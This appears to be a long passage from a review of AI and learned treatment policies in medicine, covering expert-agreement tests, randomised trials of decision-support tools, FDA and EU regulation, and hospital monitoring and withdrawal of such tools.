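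A rule's agreement with experts does not measure how often it chooses the best treatment. Suppose that experts choose the best treatment for 900 of 1,000 patients. A rule that chooses the best treatment for all 1,000 agrees with the experts 90% of the time. So does a rule that copies the experts' 100 mistakes and makes 100 of its own among the other patients, though it is right for only 800. A rule that agreed with the experts on every patient would be right for 900, the same number as the experts.

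Doctors face the same difficulty at the bedside, because a learned rule can improve care only where it differs from what they would have done, and those are the recommendations they have most reason to reject. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor who rejects every surprising recommendation is well protected from the tool's errors but gets no benefit from it.

A study of type 2 diabetes shows what happens when doctors judge advice that departs from guidelines. Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, trained a neural network to follow guidelines, then adjusted it using the results of 597 past courses of treatment. Twelve general practitioners and 12 specialists reviewed its advice for 18 patients in three groups:

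| Change the model recommended | Doctors' main response |
|---|---|
| Replace a GLP-1 drug with an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug | Sceptical because of cost and side effects; most preferred to keep the GLP-1 drug and stop insulin cautiously |
| Replace insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor | Useful, but insulin should come down gradually |
| Stop insulin in patients with high blood sugar | Reluctant; specialists thought blood sugar was too high |

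The doctors did not routinely follow the advice, and general practitioners and specialists did not differ significantly in acceptance. The most useful result is the doctors' reasons, such as the model's omission of drug doses. The model can recommend stopping insulin but does not show how to reduce it. A developer could add both the dose and a tapering plan.

The doctors were right to hold back if the model's advice was no better than the guidelines, but the study can't show whether that was so. In past records, patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice reached their blood sugar and weight targets in 22 of 34 cases, compared with 20 of 37 when treatment followed the guidelines, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Records of the same patient could also appear in both the training and the test data. Some of the authors work for Metadvice, a Swiss company.

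Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, made agreement with experts a harder test by giving the experts hindsight. Their model, GLUCOSE, recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after heart surgery. Two senior endocrinologists worked out the doses they would have given 20 past patients. They had each patient's whole record, including how blood glucose had responded to the actual doses, while GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour.

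In the ten patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 units for the doctors who had treated the patients. In ten patients from other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Six other clinicians then chose doses with the same hindsight. The senior intensive-care doctors' doses were slightly closer to the endocrinologists' than GLUCOSE's were, and those of the junior doctors and nurse practitioners were slightly further away, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Two other senior doctors rated all the dosing plans without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as safe, effective and acceptable as the clinicians'.

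Blinding and hindsight make this better evidence than simple agreement with usual care, but it is still weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors. A plan that matched the endocrinologists for 23 hours and gave 20 units too much in the remaining hour would have an average error of 0.83 units, which is lower than GLUCOSE's. About 7% of patients in the study's data had a low glucose reading, so a typical sample of 20 would include only one or two. The evaluation also didn't test how clinicians would use the recommended doses, because none of them treated a patient with GLUCOSE's advice on the screen.

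Agreement with experts is a much better test when the aim is to spread their skill. A tool could be valuable if it helps a junior doctor dose insulin as an endocrinologist would, even if it never improves on the endocrinologist. Developers should therefore decide on their aim before they choose the test.

Lozhkina and colleagues and Desman and colleagues both propose running their models silently on live data next. The software makes recommendations for current patients, but clinicians don't see them. This can expose faults that don't show up in a tidy research dataset, such as late laboratory results and wrong units. It also shows how often, and for which patients, the tool's recommendations differ from actual care. If they rarely differ, the tool has little chance of changing outcomes, and a trial may not be worth the cost.

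## What trials with patients have found

Running a tool silently can't show whether patients do better when clinicians see its advice. To find that out, investigators have to give the tool to some clinicians and withhold it from others, preferably at random. Random assignment avoids the confounding that weakens off-policy estimates.

A trial also measures something different from the value of a rule. The value $V(d)$ assumes that every patient gets the recommended treatment, whereas clinicians in a trial can refuse. If a tool affects patients only by changing their treatment, then

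$$\text{effect of the tool}=\Pr(\text{treatment changes})\times(\text{average benefit when it changes}).$$

Suppose that following a tool's advice improves an outcome by 10 points. If the tool changes the treatment of one patient in ten, the trial will show an average benefit of 1 point. A trial may therefore show little or no benefit because the advice was poor, because clinicians ignored good advice, or because they would have chosen the same treatment without it.

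### An antidepressant chosen with the patient

PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant. Its developers used data from 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants and the records of more than 25 million primary care patients in England, according to the editorial *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. The prediction models use information such as symptom severity, earlier antidepressants, other illnesses and childhood maltreatment. The patient also ranks the "deal-breaker" side effects they most want to avoid. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes how the software combines the predictions and preferences into a ranked list of drugs, which the clinician and patient then discuss. They see three suggestions, and the whole process takes about three minutes.

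Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published a trial of the PETRUSHKA tool in *JAMA* in 2026. They randomised 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care. Of these, 520 were eligible and 493 entered the main analysis.

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks for any reason | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
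| Stopped within 8 weeks because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Self-rated depression at 24 weeks (0–27, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Self-rated anxiety at 24 weeks (0–21, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The adjusted relative risk of stopping was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88), and for every ten patients who used the tool, about one more stayed on the first drug than with usual care. That difference is worthwhile if the drug is helping, but a prompt switch away from an unsuitable drug can also be good care. By eight weeks, 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant.

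The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Self-rated symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, depression scores were 1.92 points better with PETRUSHKA after adjustment, but only 129 patients in each group gave a score, about half of those eligible. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients scored about 2 points worse than the missing usual-care patients, there would be no overall difference.

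Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which could have made them more hopeful when they rated their own symptoms. Assessors who did not know which group each patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks (*Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool*, Psychiatric News, 2026). This doesn't prove that the two groups did equally well, but it is a good reason not to rely on the self-ratings. Blinded assessors can't correct the main outcome, whether patients kept taking their drug, in the same way, because patients make that decision themselves and may be more willing to continue a drug they helped choose.

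The PETRUSHKA tool changed what clinicians prescribed. In usual care, 52% of patients got sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. With the tool, the most common choices were mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) and vortioxetine (24%), and at most 19% of patients got any other drug. At least 57% of patients therefore got a different antidepressant than they would have in usual care.

The investigators suggest that the tool is most useful to clinicians who are not psychiatrists. In primary care, 16% of patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), while the difference among psychiatrists' patients was not significant. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 patients, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 without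 it. Psychiatrists may need the tool less because they know more of the drugs, but 33 patients are too few to establish this.

### Prediction, preference or just a different drug?

The trial's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, describes a comparison of the whole tool with usual care. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group had a model's predictions, a structured conversation about side effects and a short list that steered their clinicians away from sertraline. Patients in usual care had none of these as part of the trial, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed to the result.

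Psychiatrist Gregory Simon titled his accompanying *JAMA* editorial "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers". He supports asking patients about their preferences because it adds little cost or delay. That's a sensible reason to ask, but the trial provides no better evidence that the preferences were responsible for the result than that the predictions were.

If the tool worked only by changing the drug, the new drug must have kept roughly 10 to 18 of every 100 patients who received it from stopping treatment. The figure is 10 if everyone's drug changed and 18 if the drug changed for only 57%. Either would be a large effect for replacing one common antidepressant with another, given that 27 in 100 patients stopped in usual care. The conversation itself may have encouraged some patients to continue.

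Investigators could test this by adding a third group, in which clinicians ask about side effects and use a printed table of how often each drug causes them. This would fairly test whether the model improves on something a clinician can read, but it would be expensive. If the printed table reduced the share of patients who stopped treatment to 20% and PETRUSHKA reduced it to 17%, a trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

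An even simpler test would compare the tool with offering every patient the same list of mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, since 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received one of these drugs. If the tool did no better than this list, its benefit would come from a better set of first choices and not from matching drugs to patients.

### Predicted remission and a guideline

The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* calls PETRUSHKA the first mental health prediction tool shown to be effective. But *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a benefit in a smaller trial of another such tool, software from the Montreal company Aifred Health.

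The software has two separate parts. A decision tree based on the 2016 Canadian depression guidelines uses the patient's current treatment and change in symptoms to give advice at every visit, and lists standard doses. A neural network, trained on 9,042 patients from 21 studies, estimates the probability of remission with each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. Clinicians see these options ranked by that probability, along with guideline treatments for which the network has too little data, and can choose any treatment.

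The investigators randomised 47 clinicians instead of individual patients, because a clinician who had used the software for one patient might treat the next one differently. Clinicians in the control group were trained in the same guidelines and received the results of patients' questionnaires. This is a stricter comparison than usual care because the control clinicians had the same raw information. Neither the patients nor the raters who assessed them knew which group the patients were in.

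After screening, 74 patients entered the trial, and 61 had the follow-up score needed for the analysis.

| Outcome after up to 12 weeks | With the software | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (below 11 on a depression scale) | 12 of 42 (28.6%) | 0 of 19 | 0.01 |
| Symptoms at least halved | 17 of 42 (40.5%) | 3 of 19 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
| Average fall in score | 12.0 points | 4.9 points | 0.05 |

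The remission result depends heavily on the fact that no one in the control group reached remission. Benrimoh and colleagues expected a rate of about 10% in patients like these, many of whom had recurrent depression and other psychiatric conditions. At that rate, a group of 19 would have no remissions about one time in seven. If two control patients had reached remission, which is about the number expected, the p-value would have been about 0.2.

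The groups may also have differed from the start. Clinicians knew which group they were in before they recruited patients, and those with the software enrolled 53 patients while the control clinicians enrolled 21. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians with the software may have been more motivated, which could also have improved their care. The trial randomised clinicians, but its main test of remission treated patients as independent. Recruiting clinicians enrolled only about two patients each on average, so this probably matters less than the small sample.

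Clinicians used the software, but less over time. At the first visit, 88% of those in the software group logged in and 67% opened the network's predictions. At the last visit, 56% logged in and 47% opened the guideline advice. Few looked at the predictions after the first visit. The designers intended this, because the network cannot revise its estimates after a treatment fails. The paper does not report how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked drug.

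This gap matters because the network tended to rank escitalopram first, so a clinician who followed it would often have made the same choice as one who started every patient on escitalopram. The guideline advice may have contributed more by prompting clinicians to adjust treatment at later visits, but the trial tested the two together and can't show which one helped.

The trial ended early because pandemic delays used up its funds. Many of the investigators worked for Aifred Health or owned shares in it. Three patients in the software group and none in the control group had serious adverse events, which the site investigators judged unrelated to the software. The result is encouraging and justifies the larger, independent trial that Benrimoh and colleagues call for, but it is too uncertain to support adopting the tool.

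### Insulin doses confirmed on the morning round

Insulin dosing is closer to the repeated decisions in sepsis, because the right dose today depends on what happened after yesterday's. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 people with type 2 diabetes who had been admitted to specialist wards at three Chinese hospitals because their blood sugar was poorly controlled.

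Doctors first chose the type of insulin schedule. In the intervention group, the software read each patient's record and recommended doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed and confirmed these doses on their morning rounds. In the control group, senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses themselves. Each patient was in the trial for five days.

Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%). The tool's effect in this trial is therefore close to the effect of the rule itself, which is rare for software whose advice clinicians can refuse.

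Patients wore a sensor that recorded their glucose continuously, but neither they nor their doctors saw the readings. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0).

The aim was to show that the software was not much worse than the specialists. Before the trial, the investigators set the largest acceptable loss at 6 percentage points, or 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the confidence interval was a loss of 2.7 points, or 39 minutes, so the software was non-inferior by this test. The trial did not show that it was better. Glucose before breakfast was lower with the software (131 against 142 mg/dL), but the investigators treat this and the other secondary results as exploratory.

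All the patients were on endocrinology wards, where the doctors checking the doses worked in the specialty. A system that matches a senior endocrinologist would be very useful on a ward without one, but a doctor on a surgical ward, for example, might miss an error that an endocrinology doctor would catch. The trial also excluded patients who had surgery during their stay and those with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, which are common reasons why insulin is hard to dose in hospital.

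The adoption rate doesn't show how carefully physicians checked the recommendations. Physicians in this trial did not adopt 1.1% of them, while doctors in the simulated ward stopped 29% of safe recommendations. The advice may have been sensible enough to need little change, or physicians may have become used to confirming it. Independent specialists could help settle this by reviewing a sample of the accepted doses without knowing who or what had proposed them.

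No patient's glucose fell below 40 mg/dL in either group, but only 75 patients used the software, so the true risk could be as high as about 4%. Five days of good glucose control also can't show whether patients had fewer complications or went home sooner.

Other trials do little to fill these gaps. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers seven randomised trials, including this one, found in a search up to July 2026. Five involved type 1 diabetes. The tools ranged from dose calculators to pumps that deliver insulin automatically, and one of the pump trials had only six participants. Severe low blood sugar did not increase in any of the trials. They were too different to combine, and most were small and short, so the review makes a stronger case for further trials than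 for routine use.

### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

A much larger trial tested AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, with instructions to follow Kenyan guidelines. The clinician then sees a green, yellow or red signal with advice on diagnosis and treatment, without having to ask for it. The tool does not apply a rule learned from patients' outcomes, and GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026.

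Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. A panel of family physicians judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

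Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics had different proportions of AI and control patients. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is better, and its range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

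Clinicians often followed only part of the advice, so patients missed some of the possible benefit. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28%.

The panel also compared notes from 2,000 consultations and found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. This may overstate the improvement in care, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the notes. The investigators found no clear difference in the specific treatment decisions they examined, such as antibiotics for fever and drugs for high blood pressure.

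An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians who used AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This result and the trial's could both be right. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but many failures are not caused by clinician error, so 13% fewer treatment errors may reduce failures by less than 13%. Detecting even a 13% fall would take about 64,000 patients in each group, using the trial's own allowance for similarities among one clinician's patients.

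The investigators found no sign that AI Consult caused harm, but the trial could not rule out rare harms. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group.

### When doctors stop opening the tool

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models, in an Israeli emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Unlike AI Consult, which gave its advice automatically, SHAKED had to be opened, and fewer doctors opened it over time.

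Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 12% chance six hours later.

Yesil attributes the pattern to fatigue, which is plausible, but busier hours or simpler remaining tasks could also produce it. The fall over four weeks may also reflect the novelty wearing off. Doctors used the tool more for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for decisions where they expected it to help.

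Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. This is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because doctors often didn't see it and a patient can receive better treatment without leaving sooner. The comparison was also not randomised, so differences between the units could have hidden an effect or created one. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) classes the study as observational.

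Falling use is a particular problem for treatment rules that guide a series of decisions. A sepsis policy, for example, needs a doctor's attention every few hours, including at the end of a night shift. A short trial with enthusiastic doctors could therefore overstate how much the tool will change treatment a year later. Investigators should report average use and also break it down by hour and by week.

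### Learned policies in intensive care

The learned sepsis and blood-pressure policies described in earlier sections do not have trial evidence like that for insulin. Their evidence comes from hospital records or from experiments with simulated patients and written cases, and none of these studies randomised patients to care with or without a learned policy. Someone may have run such a trial of another sepsis, vasopressor or ventilation policy.

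In a 1999 ventilator trial, East, Heermann, Morris and colleagues randomised patients to computerised instructions, but experts had written those instructions, so the trial isn't evidence that a rule learned from records is safe.

A trial in intensive care can measure deaths, which, unlike depression scores, do not depend on what the patient or the assessor expects. But it would need many patients. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5% of patients died. If a policy reduced this to 20%, and doctors always followed it, a trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

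Doctors would not always follow the AI's advice. If their refusals halved the possible benefit, the trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group. Even half may be optimistic, because in the 2023 think-aloud experiment, seeing the AI's advice raised the rate at which doctors matched it by only about nine percentage points. If the advice produced only 9% of the possible benefit, the trial would need more than 500,000 patients in each group. This calculation is crude because it leaves out any benefit from advice that doctors followed in part, but it shows why investigators should measure how much a tool changes treatment before they plan a trial of survival.

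A trial could instead measure hours of low blood pressure, much as Ying and colleagues measured glucose, and would need far fewer patients. But a trial that measured only blood pressure could favour a policy that causes more deaths. The AI Clinician's developers chose survival as their reward because of this same risk.

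## Regulatory approval and monitoring in use

After testing a tool, a developer must also find out whether the law treats it as a medical device. In the United States, this depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of its advice. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes.

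Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

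The first two criteria depend on the type of data. A single potassium result counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges that many cases fall between the two, and it treats hourly heart rates taken from a patient's record as a pattern.

### What clinicians must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information:

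- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it covers;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- the relevant facts about each patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

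Independent review is a looser requirement than readability. The FDA asks for this background "regardless of the complexity of the software" and lists AI among the methods a developer might describe. A well-documented neural network could therefore pass, while a decision list could fail if its developer doesn't explain how it was derived. A readable rule still has an advantage, because the FDA also wants clinicians to see how the logic applied to their patient, and software can show the exact steps of a short rule.

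One of the FDA's examples is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because it doesn't adequately identify its inputs, show that the training and validation data were independent, or name the variables that most influenced its advice.

Adding a list of those variables would help the software meet the criterion, but it might not make the software safer, since such a list barely affected doctors' doses in the AI Clinician experiments. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the criterion. Those tests should include deliberately wrong advice.

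### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

A treatment rule returns one treatment, which is a problem under the third criterion. Under the FDA guidance, software can meet this criterion by giving a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not by giving "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Under an exception added in the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. An example is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

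The exception is hard to apply to learned rules, which are most useful when several treatments are reasonable and the data may show which one suits a particular patient. A strict reading of the exception excludes those decisions. The antibiotic example suggests a looser reading, since doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for the same infection.

Developers can avoid this uncertainty by showing a ranked list, but listing options did not help physicians in the October 2026 sepsis experiment. The guidance therefore gives developers a legal reason to choose a display that has not been shown to improve decisions.

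Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. It doesn't define urgency in hours, but its examples are broad, including a prediction of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours and a tool that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure.

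### Applying the criteria to three tools

The table applies the FDA's criteria and examples to three kinds of tool. The agency could reach a different view of a real product.

| Criterion | Software that applies a printed decision list | Web tool for choosing an antidepressant | Sepsis policy that updates every four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: data | Passes if it uses single results whose relevance is well accepted | Probably passes | Probably fails, because it uses repeated readings |
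| 3: recommendation | Passes if it shows options; a single treatment needs the exception | Passes with a ranked list for the clinician | Fails if it gives a specific dose |
| 4: independent review | Passes with enough background on data and validation | Depends on what it discloses | Fails because the decision is urgent |
| Likely status | Often outside regulation | Could be either | Medical device |

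The guidance doesn't apply to a decision list on paper, which isn't software, but its criteria do apply once a program reads the patient's record and applies the list. The bipolar depression list described earlier uses race as an input for no stated reason. The FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of each input, so software running this list might fail the second criterion even though anyone can read the rule.

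The FDA gives two similar examples that are relevant to the antidepressant tool. Both programs use a database of clinical studies, one to rank cancer drugs and the other to rank depression treatments. The cancer program falls outside device regulation, but the depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on drug labels. Its developer could add all three without changing the ranking.

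PETRUSHKA would be a harder case in the United States. Its predictions draw on patient records as well as trials, so a clinician can't check them by reading trial reports alone. Patients also see its suggestions, and the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. Whether the FDA treats PETRUSHKA as a device might therefore depend on whether the developer presents it as advice for the clinician alone or for the patient as well.

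The sepsis policy would remain a medical device even if its developers made it much simpler. A program running the 19-region table for low blood pressure would still use repeated measurements to guide urgent treatment, so its developer would have to meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Readability could still help reviewers and doctors find mistakes.

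### European device law and the AI Act

European device law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis dosing tool would probably be class III. From class IIa upwards, an independent body called a notified body must assess the device or its manufacturer's quality system before sale.

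The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech* says this covers most AI-enabled medical devices. According to the European Parliament, a 2026 amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. The change should make little difference to treatment software that is itself a medical device.

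Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output, and to provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Neither article requires a rule that clinicians can work through by hand, but an override button alone would not be enough, because clinicians also need to know when to use it.

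These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, including medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments setting these dates were in force by 29 July 2026. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a developer can't wait until 2028 to seek certification.

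It is less clear whether a short learned rule counts as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. A program running the Ottawa ankle rules might qualify, although statistical analysis helped shape the rules. A policy tree chosen by an algorithm is less likely to qualify, even if it is just as short.

### What American record software must disclose

Health record software in the United States is also subject to disclosure rules, but these are about to change. Developers who want federal certification must follow rules set by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). For predictive tools that developers supply with their software, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires plain-language descriptions that selected users can open. The software must also indicate when certain details are unavailable.

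There are 31 of these details, known as source attributes. They include who funded the tool, which patients it suits, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The requirement took effect in January 2025.

ONC has now decided to remove it in a final rule called HTI-5, published as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). The old requirements remain until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also no longer requires developers to manage the risks of these tools and keep their risk practices up to date.

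According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions and that the requirement discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams. This objection is strong because a safety team can use the description to compare a tool's results with its developer's claims, even if no clinician opens it.

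Some disclosure will continue under the FDA's fourth criterion, which covers much of the same information. But the FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers can judge for themselves whether their software qualifies. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to request them again whenever the model changes. Large hospitals may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but small clinics may have less.

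### The evidence ladder

None of these rules covers how a hospital should introduce a learned policy safely. Zhao's evidence ladder sets out a sequence of six rungs for doing this, and the third column below applies each rung to a sepsis dosing policy.

| Rung | Question | Evidence for a sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Doctors accept the time step, treatments and reward |
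| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Doctors used the recommended doses in similar patients, and the records show the reasons |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimation methods agree, and the policy beats simple alternatives |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | It holds in later years, at other hospitals and under other rewards |
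| Prospective study | Does the tool help in real care? | Silent running, limited use and a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a way to withdraw the tool |

Zhao argues that the ladder's higher rungs depend on the lower ones and can't replace them. This seems too strict for estimating benefit, because a good randomised trial measures it directly. The lower rungs still matter after a trial, since they help show which patients and hospitals the result applies to. The ladder is a reasoned proposal from a narrative review, and nobody has shown that hospitals that follow it have fewer accidents.

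Zhao also says that developers should not rely only on reward penalties to enforce absolute clinical limits, because the algorithm can still break a limit when doing so gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty subtracts. The penalties added to the AI Clinician's reward had this weakness, and most of its hazardous recommendations remained.

### From silent running to full release

The hospital should set a pass mark for silent running before it sees the results. For the heart failure tool, the team might require that 99% of its recommendations use a weight in kilograms and a potassium result taken since the last dose change. Clinicians should also review a sample of cases in which the tool and the doctor chose different doses. If the laboratory changes its software during the silent period, the team should restart the count.

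A limited release might begin in one clinic, during hours when a senior doctor is available. The hospital can then add one setting at a time, with night shifts as a separate step, and check the results before each expansion.

Every recommendation needs a version number, because a change to the rule, the data connection or the screen can affect what doctors do. A new version should first run silently beside the current one, and the hospital should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. If the FDA regulates the tool, a major change may need another review. Developers can ask the agency to approve a plan for specified changes in advance.

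The log should let an investigator reconstruct each decision. For the heart failure patient, it would record the rule's version, her weight, eGFR and potassium, the times of the tests, the recommended dose of 50 mg and whether the doctor saw the recommendation. It would also record the doctor's order, any reason for refusing the advice and the dose the patient actually took. Zhao notes that a drug ordered in the record may never have reached the patient, so the dose taken matters when someone later estimates the drug's effect.

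### When to withdraw the tool

Some events should stop the tool immediately, such as a recommendation above the maximum dose. Others need a statistical threshold because they also happen with good care. Suppose that 4% of heart failure patients normally develop dangerously high potassium within a month of a dose increase, and the tool prompts 100 increases a month. The hospital pauses the tool if eight or more of those patients develop the problem.

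If the true rate stays at 4%, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 5% of months. If the rate doubles to 8%, the threshold will trigger a pause in about 55% of months. A lower threshold would detect harm sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital should decide whether delayed detection or false alarms are worse before anyone has a reason to defend the tool.

Monitoring is much less likely to detect harm in small groups. Suppose that only ten of the 100 patients are over 85, and the hospital sets a threshold of two cases a month for them. The false-alarm rate is similar, about 6%, but the hospital has only a 19% chance each month of detecting a doubling of risk, so an alarm would take more than five months on average. A lack of alarms among the oldest patients would therefore be weak evidence that the tool is safe for them. The hospital should also combine results over longer periods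 and across hospitals.

The tool can also change how often doctors detect harm. If it prompts more potassium tests, doctors will find cases they used to miss, and the recorded rate of harm may rise even as patients become safer. Hospitals should track the number of tests alongside the number of abnormal results, and include outcomes that depend less on testing, such as emergency admissions.

### What overrides can show

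The rate at which doctors override a tool's advice is hard to interpret. A doctor may reject advice because it is wrong, because the patient has a condition missing from the record, or because the doctor has made a mistake. A falling rate could mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it.

A hospital that monitors only the total override rate could also easily miss a rise in unsafe advice. At the rates from the simulated sepsis ward, doctors would stop about 32% of all advice if 5% of it were unsafe, and about 34% if 10% were unsafe.

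Override records can still reveal a problem worth investigating. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This shows that the AI and the reviewers applied very different standards, though it doesn't prove that every reversal was right.

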